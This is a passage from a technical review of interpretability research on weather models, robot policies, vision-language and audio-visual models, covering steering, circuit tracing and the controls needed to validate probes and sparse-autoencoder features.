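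Training may matter too. Walrus is trained to predict the flow itself, so its internal state must determine the velocities it outputs. V-JEPA 2 is trained to predict its own representations, which need not store motion in a form that is easy to change. Simulations also tend to vary one physical setting at a time, which ordinary videos rarely do. These explanations are untested because nobody has applied the same intervention and measurement to both models.

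The number of directions also depends on how one counts. For each layer, Wiliński and colleagues use a difference that contains a separate vector for every position in the series. Such a difference can encode a whole pattern over time or space, so it is a less compact form of control than adding the same vector at every position.

### A hurricane feature in a weather model

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) checked a steered model's output against physical laws. The model was GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, which learned from 40 years of reconstructed global weather and predicts six hours ahead at each step. GraphCast internally represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, each with a vector of 512 numbers that passes through 16 layers. The researchers trained SAEs on these vectors at layer 8.

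MacMillan and Ouellette found features in GraphCast for tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air), heavy rainfall and daytime heating in dry regions. Two other features tracked the yearly growth and retreat of sea ice in the Arctic and Antarctic, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts ice extent. They suggest that the model infers it, but acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. Because ice extent follows the seasons, a feature for seasonal cooling could look similar. Years with unusually little ice would be a better test.

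An SAE trained on an untrained GraphCast also produced features with daily and yearly cycles, so these cycles alone are weak evidence of what the model learned. The most active features from the untrained model mostly corresponded to fixed regions of the globe, while those from the trained model followed the weather more closely. Some features in the trained model were active at particular points of the internal mesh regardless of the weather, perhaps because those points have more long-range connections.

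To find the cyclone feature, the researchers fitted a separate probe to each feature and compared its predictions with hand-labelled storm maps. The best feature had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. Cyclones cover about one mesh point in 10,000, so 0.48 is far better than chance, but the feature misses many labelled points or responds at many unlabelled ones.

They then changed this feature while GraphCast forecast Hurricane Ida (2021). At every six-hour step for ten days, they multiplied the feature's strength by 1 + γ and left everything else, including the SAE's error, unchanged. As γ rose from −0.5 to 0.5, the forecast storm grew steadily stronger, with higher winds and lower central pressure. It kept roughly the same path and weakened over land at every setting except γ = 0.5, where it grew unphysically without limit.

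The repeated edits probably explain this runaway growth. A stronger storm makes the feature more active at the next step, and the edit then multiplies it again. If nothing held the storm back, a 5% increase at each of 40 steps would multiply its strength by about 7, and a 50% increase would multiply it by about 11 million. The rest of the forecast evidently limits the growth at small γ but not at γ = 0.5. Multiplying an inactive feature has no effect, so the method can strengthen a storm but can't create one from clear weather.

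A faster wind alone would not make a realistic hurricane. Around the eye, the pressure gradient has to balance the wind's tendency to fly outwards and the effect of the Earth's rotation:

g · dZ/dr = v²/r + f·v

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the eye, v is the wind speed around it, g is gravity and f measures the effect of rotation. At 50 km from the eye, with a wind of 50 metres per second and f = 0.00007, the right-hand side is 0.0535. Raising the wind to 55 metres per second increases it to 0.0644, so a 10% faster wind requires a pressure gradient about 20% steeper.

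At moderate settings, the steered forecasts kept this balance. They also largely satisfied conservation of mass and the balance between air pressure and the weight of the air above. This is much better evidence than a high wind speed alone, because steering the feature changed several quantities together in the right proportions. But it doesn't show that the feature contains all these relationships. MacMillan and Ouellette note that later layers may have corrected an unrealistic state, as other components can compensate for an ablation in a language model.

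For other weather models, *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) presents software for exploring the internal state visually.

### Robot movements and the word "slow"

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a vision-language model. Because a VLA starts from a language model, researchers can associate its components with words, even though it outputs movements instead of text.

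*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) used these associations to change how a robot moves. Each neuron in an MLP multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The researchers compared these output vectors with the vocabulary, much as the logit lens does for activations, and selected groups of neurons that promoted words such as "fast", "slow" or "up". They then held the activations of all neurons in a group at a fixed value while the robot worked. The method needs no additional training data, an advantage in robotics, where recordings are expensive.

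The first test steered OpenVLA on ten simulated household tasks by activating groups of 10 or 20 neurons at several strengths. The robot's hand moved 27.7% further on average with "fast" neurons than with "slow" ones, though the effect ranged from negligible to large depending on the settings. Both conditions were steered, so the comparison can't show whether "fast" sped the robot up or "slow" held it back. Activating "up" neurons only in the early layers had little effect, while activating them only in the late layers worked almost as well as activating them in all layers.

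On a real UR5 arm, Häon and colleagues used another policy, π₀-FAST. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without mentioning either in the instructions. Steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest movements over ten runs, and steering the "slow" neurons produced the smallest steps, but steering the "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect. They suggest that the arm's normal movement may already count as high and fast. Steering randomly chosen neurons had hardly any effect, and adding the corresponding word to the instruction had less effect than steering.

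The arm carried out steered actions only in the height test. In the speed test, it carried out the unsteered actions while the researchers calculated what each steered version would have done next. This compares the versions in identical situations, but it can't show what happens when the steered movements build up. If the arm actually moved more slowly, the policy would receive different images a second later, and the arm might fail to lift the toy.

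### Steering towards successful runs

In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to steer robots towards completing the task, a more complex target than speed or height. They recorded activations from the action expert, the part of many VLAs that turns the vision-language model's state into movements, and grouped them by whether the run succeeded or failed.

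Their method keeps the directions in which activations vary a lot in successful runs but little in failures, and weakens the others. In its simplest setting, a direction with variance λ gets a weight of λ/(λ + 1). Suppose one direction has a variance of 9 in both sets, so its weight is 0.9 for success and 0.9 for failure. A second has 9 in successful runs and 1/9 in failures, which gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The method combines the success weight s with the reversed failure weight n = 1 − failure weight:

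c = 1 / (1/s + 1/n − 1)

This gives about 0.10 for the first direction and 0.82 for the second. Each direction is then multiplied by 1 − β + βc, where β is a strength between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, the first keeps 55% of its size and the second 91%. The activation can't grow in any direction, which limits the risk of extreme states, but heavy shrinking could still remove something the robot needs.

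On ten simulated tasks, the policy π₀.₅ succeeded in 43% of runs without steering, 47% with a single difference vector, 60% with SAE features and 80% with COAST. The gain is large, but Miao and colleagues deliberately used a partly trained version of the policy because the finished version rarely failed. Each task's success rate, both without steering and with COAST, is a multiple of 1/15, so the rates probably come from 15 runs per task, not the 30 that the paper describes. On a real robot, success rose by about 40 percentage points on average over three tasks.

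COAST's effective subspace had roughly ten of the 1,024 dimensions. Success probably depends on several things, such as reaching the right place and closing the gripper at the right time, so a single average difference may mix corrections needed at different moments.

### Whether robot policies use their instructions

In a kitchen scene where the robot has always put the same bowl in the same drawer, a policy could succeed without using the instruction. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered the instructions for two policies, π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.7, in five ways. They replaced words with synonyms or with more general terms ("apple" with "fruit"), reversed directions, named objects absent from the scene, or removed the text. They then patched activations between normal and altered runs on 10,000 recorded moments and measured the error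 relative to the original demonstration.

Removing the instruction or reversing a direction had some of the largest effects. Naming an absent object affected GR00T about as much as using a synonym. This suggests that GR00T understands nouns poorly, because a synonym should have little effect on a policy that understands the instruction, while an absent object should have a large one.

The results for directions are harder to interpret. If the instruction changes from "left plate" to "right plate" and the robot correctly follows it, its error rises because the demonstration went left. The error would also rise if the change only confused the robot. For π₀.₅, a fast gradient-based estimate of the patching effects also had almost no correlation with the exact effects (0.089, compared with 0.946 for GR00T), and the two had opposite signs for directions.

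In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran policies in simulation with altered instructions to see whether the policies still completed the task. The table shows success rates with the correct instruction and with no instruction. The scene largely reveals what to do in the first group of tasks but leaves several possibilities in the second.

| Policy | Clear scene, instruction | Clear scene, none | Ambiguous scene, instruction | Ambiguous scene, none |
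|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

The policies use their instructions, especially when the picture isn't enough. The fall for π₀.₅ in clear scenes is hard to attribute, because empty instructions were also rare or absent in training. A policy can also use an instruction without understanding it. When told not to do a task, π₀.₅ did it in 29 of 30 runs. Linear probes could still identify the type of instruction from the late layers with over 99% accuracy, so the information reached those layers without having the right effect.

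Grant and colleagues also recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them during another. In 99.6% of cases, π₀.₅ followed the first task's movements more closely than the second's. On a real arm, the same method made the robot carry out the recorded task in all 26 runs in one direction of the swap and 18 of 26 in the other, while random vectors of the same length almost never did. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 runs. They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why such policies often fail when someone moves an object slightly.

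The inserted activations largely guarantee this result. They replace the state at all 50 action positions in what appear to be the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, just before the model outputs a movement. Even a policy that normally tracks objects well would repeat its recorded movements after such a replacement. Without the inserted activations, the arm reached for the object in its new position, so the policy did use its camera input in this test.

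## Tracing the computation from input to answer

When Grant and colleagues inserted recorded activations into a robot policy, the arm repeated the recorded movement, but the experiment didn't show how the camera image had produced those activations. Finding that out requires tracing the computation from input to output. The result is usually a graph called a circuit, whose nodes are attention heads, neurons or features and whose edges show how strongly one node affects another.

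### Why images are harder to trace than text

Attention has many more possible connections to trace in an image than in a short sentence. In a language model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so an attention head has 55 possible connections in a ten-token sentence. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, split into 16-by-16 patches, has 196 positions. In most vision transformers every position can attend to every other, which gives each head 38,416 possible connections. Information can also move back and forth between positions in an image, whereas in text nothing from the seventh token can reach the third. For example, information about a bird's wing can move to the patches showing the sky in one layer and back to the wing in the next.

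In activation patching, the closest image equivalent of two text prompts that differ by one word is a pair of images that differ in one object. Suppose a simulator renders a red cube beside a grey sphere, then the same scene with a blue cube, and the question is "What colour is the cube?" The researcher copies activations from the red run into the blue run, one image patch and layer at a time, and measures how much the score for "red" rises relative to the score for "blue". The cube must be in the same place in both images, because otherwise a copied patch may put part of a red cube where the second scene has only floor.

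Loosely matched pairs are easier to collect. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) pairs each prompt with a random prompt from the same task that has a different answer. The two images in a pair can therefore differ in many ways, although comparing the scores of only two answers removes the effect of some irrelevant differences.

Adding noise to an image is even easier, but it makes a poor control. Noise damages edges, colour and texture together, so a component that responds to any sharp edge may look important for naming the cube's colour. A noisy image also provides no alternative answer, such as "blue", to compare with "red". Noise may push the model into unfamiliar states too, as it probably does in text models.

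To avoid such effects, *CIRCUITPROBE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces visual tokens with the average visual token from 10,000 photographs. This is probably closer to what the model normally receives, but no real patch produces the average, and averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector.

### Estimating many effects at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component at every position. Most studies of images therefore use attribution patching, which estimates each effect from a gradient:

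effect ≈ (a′ − a) · g

Here, a is the activation in the original run, a′ is the activation in the other run, and g is the rate at which the answer's score changes with the activation. One backward pass gives g for all components.

The estimate fails when the rate changes between a and a′. Suppose the score equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that, with a = 3 and a′ = 0. The score actually falls by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Nikankin and colleagues average the slope over five steps between the two inputs. In this example, the slopes at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 average 0.2, which gives an estimated fall of 0.6. Checking some of the estimates by exact patching is worthwhile, because a gradient-based estimate was almost unrelated to the exact effects in one of Wulff and Cangelosi's two robot policies.

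### Circuits in image classifiers

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues make the graph small enough for a person to read. They trained SAEs on every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled images. They labelled 200 features in each layer by hand, about 6,600 in total.

Early features mostly responded to colours, lines and other patterns within a patch, and later ones to parts of objects and whole objects. One early feature detected L-shaped corners only when they fitted inside a patch. Moving an object by a few pixels can therefore change how early features respond, which is another reason to keep objects in the same position in both images of a pair.

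The residual replacement model treats the features in the residual stream as nodes and connects each layer directly to the next. It makes two simplifications. It leaves out the attention heads and MLPs between the layers, and it averages each feature over all positions, so the graph has one "wheel" node per layer instead of 196. Because only the averages matter, the gradients can be computed about 200 times faster, in a few seconds per image. The importance of the edge from feature u to a later feature d is

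I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u₀)

where m is the score of the predicted class and u₀ is the feature's median strength over the dataset. If u is 5 and its median is 1, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 2 to the score, the edge has an importance of 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4. The method selects the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the layer below with the strongest edges to those, and so on down to the first layer.

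Faithfulness measures how much of the class score remains when the model keeps only the circuit. It is 0% when the model keeps no features and 100% when it keeps all of them. The table shows the average over circuits of different sizes, on 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

| Circuit | Labelled-image model | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features, basic selection | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
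| Features, full method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Neurons, full method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

The full method selects features by their edges and also corrects for noisy gradients. This correction accounts for most of the gain over the basic selection. The circuits reproduce the score more completely than they describe the internal steps. When Kim and colleagues removed a circuit's features in one layer, the circuit's later features lost only about 54% of their strength on average, compared with 31–36% for random circuits, so much of what drives the later features comes from outside the circuit.

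In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, features for green dominate layers 0 to 5. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6, features for round fruit by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9.

In the circuit for "freight car", the final feature depends on features for containers and wheels, but also on one for graffiti, a spurious cue that the model learned because many freight cars in ImageNet have graffiti on them. Kim and colleagues looked for such cues in seven classes, using one image per class, and removed one feature for each class. They then tested how well the model's scores separated images of the real object from images with only the cue. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, from 0.849 to 0.848. A method that analyses all the training images in a class reached an AUC of 0.917.

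This is a useful result for such a small edit, but earlier work had already identified spurious cues in these classes, so the researchers knew roughly what to look for. The test therefore doesn't show how often a person would notice an unknown cue in a circuit.

### The same task as an image and as text

In most VLMs the image comes before the question, so the visual tokens can't receive information from the question. Text positions get information from the image through attention. Each one forms a query, compares it with the key stored at every image position, and collects the values where the two match. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) studied these keys and values and found that, in a third of the questions about artistic style in one benchmark, the language model contained the visual information needed for the right answer but didn't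 use it in its output.

Nikankin and colleagues looked for where the processing of images and text diverges. They gave three VLMs five tasks, each in an image form and a text form. In one task, for example, the model counted the bananas in either a picture or a list of words. For each form, they found the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, the text circuits contained 7% of the model's components and the image circuits contained 15%.

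They then divided each circuit into three parts, which process the data (the picture or the list), the question, and the last position, where the answer appears. They measured how many components the two versions share, after correcting for chance. They also replaced each part of one circuit with the corresponding part of the other.

| Part of the circuit | Components shared | Faithfulness after the swap |
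|---|---|---|
| Data | Almost none | No better than with random components |
| Question | 12% | Still high |
| Last position | 38% | Still high |

The parts that process the question share few components, yet either set can replace the other. Counting shared components alone would therefore exaggerate the difference between the two forms. The two forms differ mainly in how the model processes the data, although the swap test is cruder there. A word in a list has no matching image patch, so the researchers had to ignore positions and apply the swapped components at every data position, which may itself have lowered faithfulness.

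### Copying later visual states into earlier layers

Models are usually better at the text version of these tasks. Nikankin and colleagues noticed that visual tokens gradually come to resemble the activations for the matching text, but mostly in late layers, after the question has already read much of the image. They tested whether earlier access would help with a method called back-patching:

1. Run the model on the image and question, and save the visual tokens from a layer in the second half of the network.
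2. Run it again, and insert the saved tokens at a layer in the first half.
3. Let the remaining layers continue as usual.

The visual tokens thus pass through some layers twice, and the question tokens can attend to the more text-like version. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. Accuracy at recognising the sentiment of a scene rose by 17.8 points in the model Pixtral, which accounts for about a quarter of the total gain over all 15 combinations of model and task. Accuracy at recalling facts about a pictured person or landmark rose by at most 2.4 points.

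The researchers searched over pairs of layers and report the best one. A 28-layer model has 195 possible pairs, and they also tried inserting one, three or five layers at a time, so part of the gain could come from choosing the best of many results. As a control, they applied back-patching to the text versions, where the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. This suggests extra processing alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the text versions started with higher accuracy and had less room to improve, so the control is somewhat weak.

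### Tracing features through a VLM

A circuit of attention heads and neurons shows where a computation happens but reveals little about what each step represents. Yang, Xiong and colleagues traced named features through Gemma-3-4B in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026). They trained a transcoder for each of the language model's 34 layers to imitate that layer's MLP using 48 active features at a time. A separate error node holds whatever each transcoder failed to reproduce.

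To calculate how features affect one another, they hold the attention patterns fixed at the values the model computed for one prompt, along with the scaling factors in its normalisation steps. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

contribution of s to t = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the strength of the earlier feature and w is the weight of the path between the two. For example, a "reddish disc" feature with a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.5 would contribute 1.5 to a "Mars" feature. Gemma 3 lets visual tokens attend to one another in both directions, so the researchers had to adapt software written for one-way attention.

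Researchers gave the model pictures of Mars and Earth with the same text, "This is the planet". When they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those from the Earth circuit, the later features and the output changed to Earth. They also found a "space shuttle" feature in the Mars circuit, although the picture contained no shuttle. Features that combined visual and verbal meaning appeared only from about layer 20.

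The circuits also suggest that the model outputs "five" for a picture of a six-fingered hand because features for an ordinary hand strongly activate "five" and outweigh the features that count the fingers.

The planet experiment is good evidence that the selected features matter. However, Yang and colleagues made their edits in a version of the model that contained the transcoders, and they judged the results by inspection. People also had to group the features by hand. Tracing a simple question takes 20 minutes on one H100 processor, and finding examples to label about 1,000 features takes another 20 hours. Without a larger set of circuits, it is unclear how typical these cases are.

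Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the same model in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*. In their examples, removing the ten image patches that transcoders ranked highest for a word lowered the word's probability more than removing the ten that SAEs ranked highest. As a control, they asked questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" beside an irrelevant photograph. The traced graphs then showed very few connections from the image to the answer. Removing the highest-ranked patches also changed almost nothing, but this result is less informative, because removing any patches, whatever their rank, should leave the answer unchanged.

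They also tried to predict hallucinations from features of the graph's shape, such as how far apart the connected tokens are. On 150 answers, the AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.55 for random guessing in the same test. An AUC of 0.68 is too low for a reliable detector, and the difference in distance between correct and hallucinated answers was small.

### Models with a narrow gate

In LLaVA and similar models, information about an object reaches the text tokens mainly from the image patches that show it. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Narrow Gate* that in Chameleon and Emu3, much of the image information that reaches the text tokens instead passes through the special token that marks the end of the image. These two models are natively multimodal, meaning they were trained from scratch to generate both images and text.

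The researchers blocked attention from the text either to this end marker or to all the other image positions. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Model and task | Nothing blocked | End marker blocked | Other image positions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B, captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3, questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3, captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
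| LLaVA, questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA, captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Chameleon depends heavily on the end marker, while LLaVA hardly uses it. Emu3's captions depend mostly on the marker, but its answers to questions suffer more when the other positions are blocked. This may be because a question can concern a small detail missing from a summary of the whole image.

Serra and colleagues then copied the end marker's activation from a run on a picture of one animal into a run on a picture of another. At a suitable layer, this changed which of the two animals the model favoured in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. It had no effect in LLaVA.

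Attention weights alone would have identified the wrong token. In Chameleon's middle and final layers, 66% to 86% of the text's attention goes to the last image token, just before the end marker. But that token's activations were almost useless for telling which pictures showed the same class of animal.

Two other models, Janus and VILA-U, also generate images but spread the information over many positions, so the ability to generate images isn't enough to create a gate. Both started from a trained language model. Serra and colleagues suggest that the gate results from the combination of training from scratch, generating both text and images, and encoding images as low-level visual codes, though they didn't vary these factors separately. Further training with the end marker hidden from the text made the model with the gate use other positions. This may make a model harder to attack, because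 changing one token can no longer change its entire interpretation of an image.

### Evidence over time in video

Zhang and colleagues extended the tests on LLaVA to video language models. In a version of LLaVA-NeXT trained on video, replacing an average of 354 visual tokens on the relevant object reduced accuracy on open questions from 100% to 17.3%. Replacing 900 random tokens left accuracy at 89.3%. Information about the object therefore stays near it in video too. But Zhang and colleagues had kept only clips on which the model failed when they masked the object, so a large drop was nearly guaranteed.

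They next put the embedding of the object's name, such as "towel", at the object's positions, and accuracy recovered to 82.9%. They conclude that the model reasons with concepts close to language. But many of the questions ask which object someone used, so inserting its name probably reveals the answer.

To test whether the models use the order of frames, Zhang and colleagues rearranged the frames in clips that each model had answered correctly. Reversing the frames lowered accuracy to about 54% in two versions of LLaVA-OneVision and 79% in Qwen2.5-VL. Shuffling them lowered it to between 79% and 89%. They take this as a sign that the models collect evidence frame by frame and favour recent frames, without representing the change itself.

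The models are sensitive to order, but the results on reversed clips are hard to interpret because reversing a clip can also change the correct answer. In a reversed clip, someone who put down a cup appears to pick it up. A model that followed the action perfectly would give a new answer, and the test would count it as an error. Scoring reversed clips against new answers would show whether a model had lost track of the action or had correctly followed it in reverse.

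The researchers also looked for attention heads that combine evidence from several frames. If pₜ is the share of a head's video attention that goes to frame t, the effective number of frames is

n = 1 / Σ pₜ²

A head that attends to only one frame has n = 1, and one that divides its attention equally among four frames has n = 4. The intervention selected heads that attended to video and spread their attention widely over time, then amplified the heads' outputs in a few layers at a time.

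Amplifying the selected heads in layers 20 to 25 raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on a benchmark of questions about time from 73.6% to 76.0%. Most other settings changed the accuracy by less than half a point. The paper describes the improvement as consistent across models, but in its results one version of LLaVA-OneVision lost up to 1 point in the later layers and gained at most 0.2 elsewhere. The selected heads seem to help Qwen2.5-VL, but the evidence for the other models is weak.

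### Whether audio-visual models use sound

A video of a dog usually has the sound of a dog, so a model can describe the sound from the picture alone. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of picture and sound by swapping soundtracks between clips. This is the audio version of a matched pair, because the picture stays the same and only the sound changes. They used 500 clips, half with swapped soundtracks, and mainly studied Qwen2.5-Omni 3B.

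The model's descriptions of sounds scored 60% for accuracy with the original soundtracks and 23% with swapped ones. A logit lens on the audio positions of the swapped clips found words for the right sounds, scoring 61.4%. That score isn't fully comparable with the 23%, since the lens returns words for many positions and so has more chances to include the right one. Still, some sounds appeared in the lens output but not in the description, so at least some of the information reached the language model without affecting the answer.

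The researchers asked the model to describe what it heard. To find where the information was lost, they blocked attention from the generated words to either the sound or the video, nine layers at a time.

With matching soundtracks, blocking either the sound or the video lowered the score by only about 10%, which suggests that the model infers much of the sound from the picture. With swapped soundtracks, blocking the sound in the final layers lowered the score by up to half, so the model does use sound to some extent. Blocking the video there raised the score by about half, close to its level on matching clips, so the picture was interfering with the model's use of the sound.

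Attention weights are misleading here as well, since a small weight can evidently carry important information. In the first few layers, 40–50% of the generated words' attention goes to sound, and in later layers almost none does, yet blocking sound does the most damage in the final layers.

Selvakumar and colleagues suggest that the preference for vision comes from training. They gave the same text and video, without sound, to Qwen2.5-VL, which they treat as the audio-visual model's vision-language base. For 85% of the words describing sounds, the audio-visual model's output was among the base model's top three predictions. This is consistent with their explanation, though the base model was also given the description up to that point, which makes the next word easier to predict.

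The results concern sounds such as engines and animals, and may not hold for speech. The swapped clips are a more relevant test than ordinary video for a car that needs to respond to a siren outside the camera's view, because the source of a sound is often visible in ordinary video.

### What the graphs leave out

A graph with fixed attention patterns shows what information moved, but not why the model attended where it did. Suppose a picture shows a plate to the left of a cup and a spoon to the right, and the question is "What is left of the cup?" An attention head gives the plate a weight of 0.9 and the spoon 0.1. If each object's value adds 10 times its weight to the score for its name, "plate" gets 9 and "spoon" gets 1.

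The graph correctly traces "plate" to the plate's patches. But the word "left" affects the answer by setting the attention weights, which the graph treats as constants, so the graph has no edge for that effect. If "left" became "right", the graph would predict the same answer, but in the real model the weights would reverse and the answer would change to "spoon". This omission matters a lot for images, because choosing the right few patches out of hundreds is often the hardest part of the question.

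Kim and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their classifier circuits, which include the effects of attention only indirectly, through gradients. Averaging over positions removes more information, so their graph can show that wheels and a container both support "freight car", but not whether the wheels are under the container, unless a separate feature represents that arrangement.

Yang and colleagues' graphs begin at the visual tokens, so they omit the image encoder, which has already combined 4,096 patches into 256 tokens. If the encoder confuses two objects, the graph shows only the later effects of that error. The attention maps used to locate each token's source also sometimes miss the relevant region.

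Blocking attention tests whether a connection matters but doesn't explain how the connection formed. For the question about the cup, a researcher could copy only the head's query from a run with "right" into the run with "left". If the head then attends to the spoon, its query carries the direction, and the researcher can trace which earlier components wrote it there. If the head still attends to the plate, the direction must enter through another component.

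## Checking that an explanation is right

A claim such as "this attention head's query carries the word 'left'" can be wrong in several ways. The activation may not contain the information, a simple probe may recover it equally well from the input image, or the model may not use it. The result may also hold only for one dataset or training run. Each possibility needs its own test and control.

### Four tests, in order

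| Question | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information present? | Probe the activations for inputs that the probe hasn't seen | The same probe with shuffled labels |
| Did the model add it? | Compare the score with the score from simpler sources | Raw pixels or sound; an untrained copy of the network |
| Does the model use it? | Change the information and measure the model's output | Random directions, with changes of equal size |
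| Does the finding hold elsewhere? | Repeat the analysis on new data | A second seed, which gives training different random starting values |

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video encoder represents a door as open or closed, and half of the clips show an open door. Guessing would then give an accuracy of 0.50.

| What the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained encoder, shuffled labels | 0.51 |
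| Raw pixels | 0.85 |
| Untrained encoder | 0.87 |
| Trained encoder | 0.90 |

A probe can detect whether the door is open from the trained encoder's states, but most of its score doesn't depend on the encoder. A probe on raw pixels scores 0.85, perhaps because an open door lets in more light. A probe on the untrained encoder scores 0.87, and training raises this to 0.90. Clips in which the brightness doesn't reveal whether the door is open would be a better test.

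A network can make the information in a picture's pixels easier to read, but it can't add information about the picture that the pixels don't contain. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained probes to count the holes in pictures of a frozen lake. The probes were right 66–69% of the time on the image encoder's output, but 81% at layer 17 of the language model, which receives the picture only through that encoder.

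In the test of use, "equal size" means that both changes move the activation the same distance. Suppose an activation has 1,024 dimensions, a length of 10, and a component of 4 along the probe's direction. Removing that component moves the activation by 4. The component along a random direction is typically about 10/√1024, or 0.3, so removing it hardly changes anything. By comparison, the probe's direction would look important whatever it represents. Adding a random vector of length 4 is a fairer control.

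The researcher should also measure the effect on the model's output or at a later layer, rather than with the probe that supplied the direction, as the work on the plausibility vector in VideoMAE showed.

### Information that a model has but ignores

A vision-language model may call a red traffic light green because its visual tokens don't encode the colour, or because they do but the model doesn't use it. A better image encoder would help only in the first case. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each happens in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They showed the models about 6,000 photographs and asked for the colour, material or shape of an object, giving a list of possible answers.

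The first probe applies the logit lens to the visual tokens inside a box around the object. For a red traffic light, it calculates the share of other colour words that rank below "red" at each layer. A small classifier then combines these shares across layers. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. The best combination of the two had an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

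When the model answered wrongly, the probes still found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of cases for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen. Since probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated bounds. Let u be the share of errors for which the probes find no evidence, and let q be the same share after adding noise to the object. The researchers assume that when the evidence is truly missing, the probes fail to find it at least as often as they do on the noisy pictures. If m is the share of errors with missing evidence, then

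m·q ≤ u, so m ≤ u/q

With round numbers, if u is 0.16 and q is 0.70, then m is at most 0.23, and the model failed to use available evidence in at least 77% of its errors. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. A similar upper bound uses photographs whose surroundings are blurred to make the object stand out. For LLaVA, blurring raised the detection rate by only about two percentage points, so this bound rules out little.

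The assumption behind the lower bound could fail. If the visual tokens encode that the object is a banana but not its colour, the lens may still rank "yellow" highly because the words "banana" and "yellow" often occur together. Noise over the object hides its identity as well as its colour, so the noisy pictures wouldn't reveal this mistake.

The answer key may inflate the estimates too. It counts "off white" as grey and "octagonal" as triangular. A model that calls an off-white wall white is marked wrong, but the probes can learn the key's conventions because they were trained on it. Checking a sample of the errors by hand would show how much this matters.

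Veikherman and colleagues also tested whether the models could use the evidence. They increased the attention from every text token to the object's visual tokens, in all layers. This corrected 25.2% of the errors for which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the other errors. It also made just under 5% of the correct answers wrong. The difference in correction rates supports their diagnosis, but about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained. Some corrections were probably luck, since a changed answer about shape has only five options.

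The reinforcement learning study also suggests that models often have trouble using visual information. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on four games and navigation tasks, which improved its answers to questions about the pictures by up to 11 percentage points. During training, probe accuracy hardly changed in the image encoder, but at layer 17 it rose from 81% to 92% on the frozen lake task. Adding a fixed amount of attention to the visual tokens of the model before this training gave part of the same improvement. The researchers searched over many values to choose that amount, so the search may account for some of the gain.

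Both studies asked about properties that are fairly easy to define and locate. Veikherman and colleagues note that questions like "Is the cat to the left of the dog?" need a different probe. Finding evidence for a cat and a dog doesn't show that the model represents how they are arranged.

### Readable features from untrained networks

An SAE can produce features that people find easy to name even if the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs trained on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights had been replaced with random numbers of similar size. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge which words in new text would activate that feature.

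The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially in larger models. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave the model a new random vector for each occurrence of a word, so the same word no longer had the same input. A random network's activations still carry information about which word it received, and an SAE can turn this into a feature for "nature" or for a full stop.

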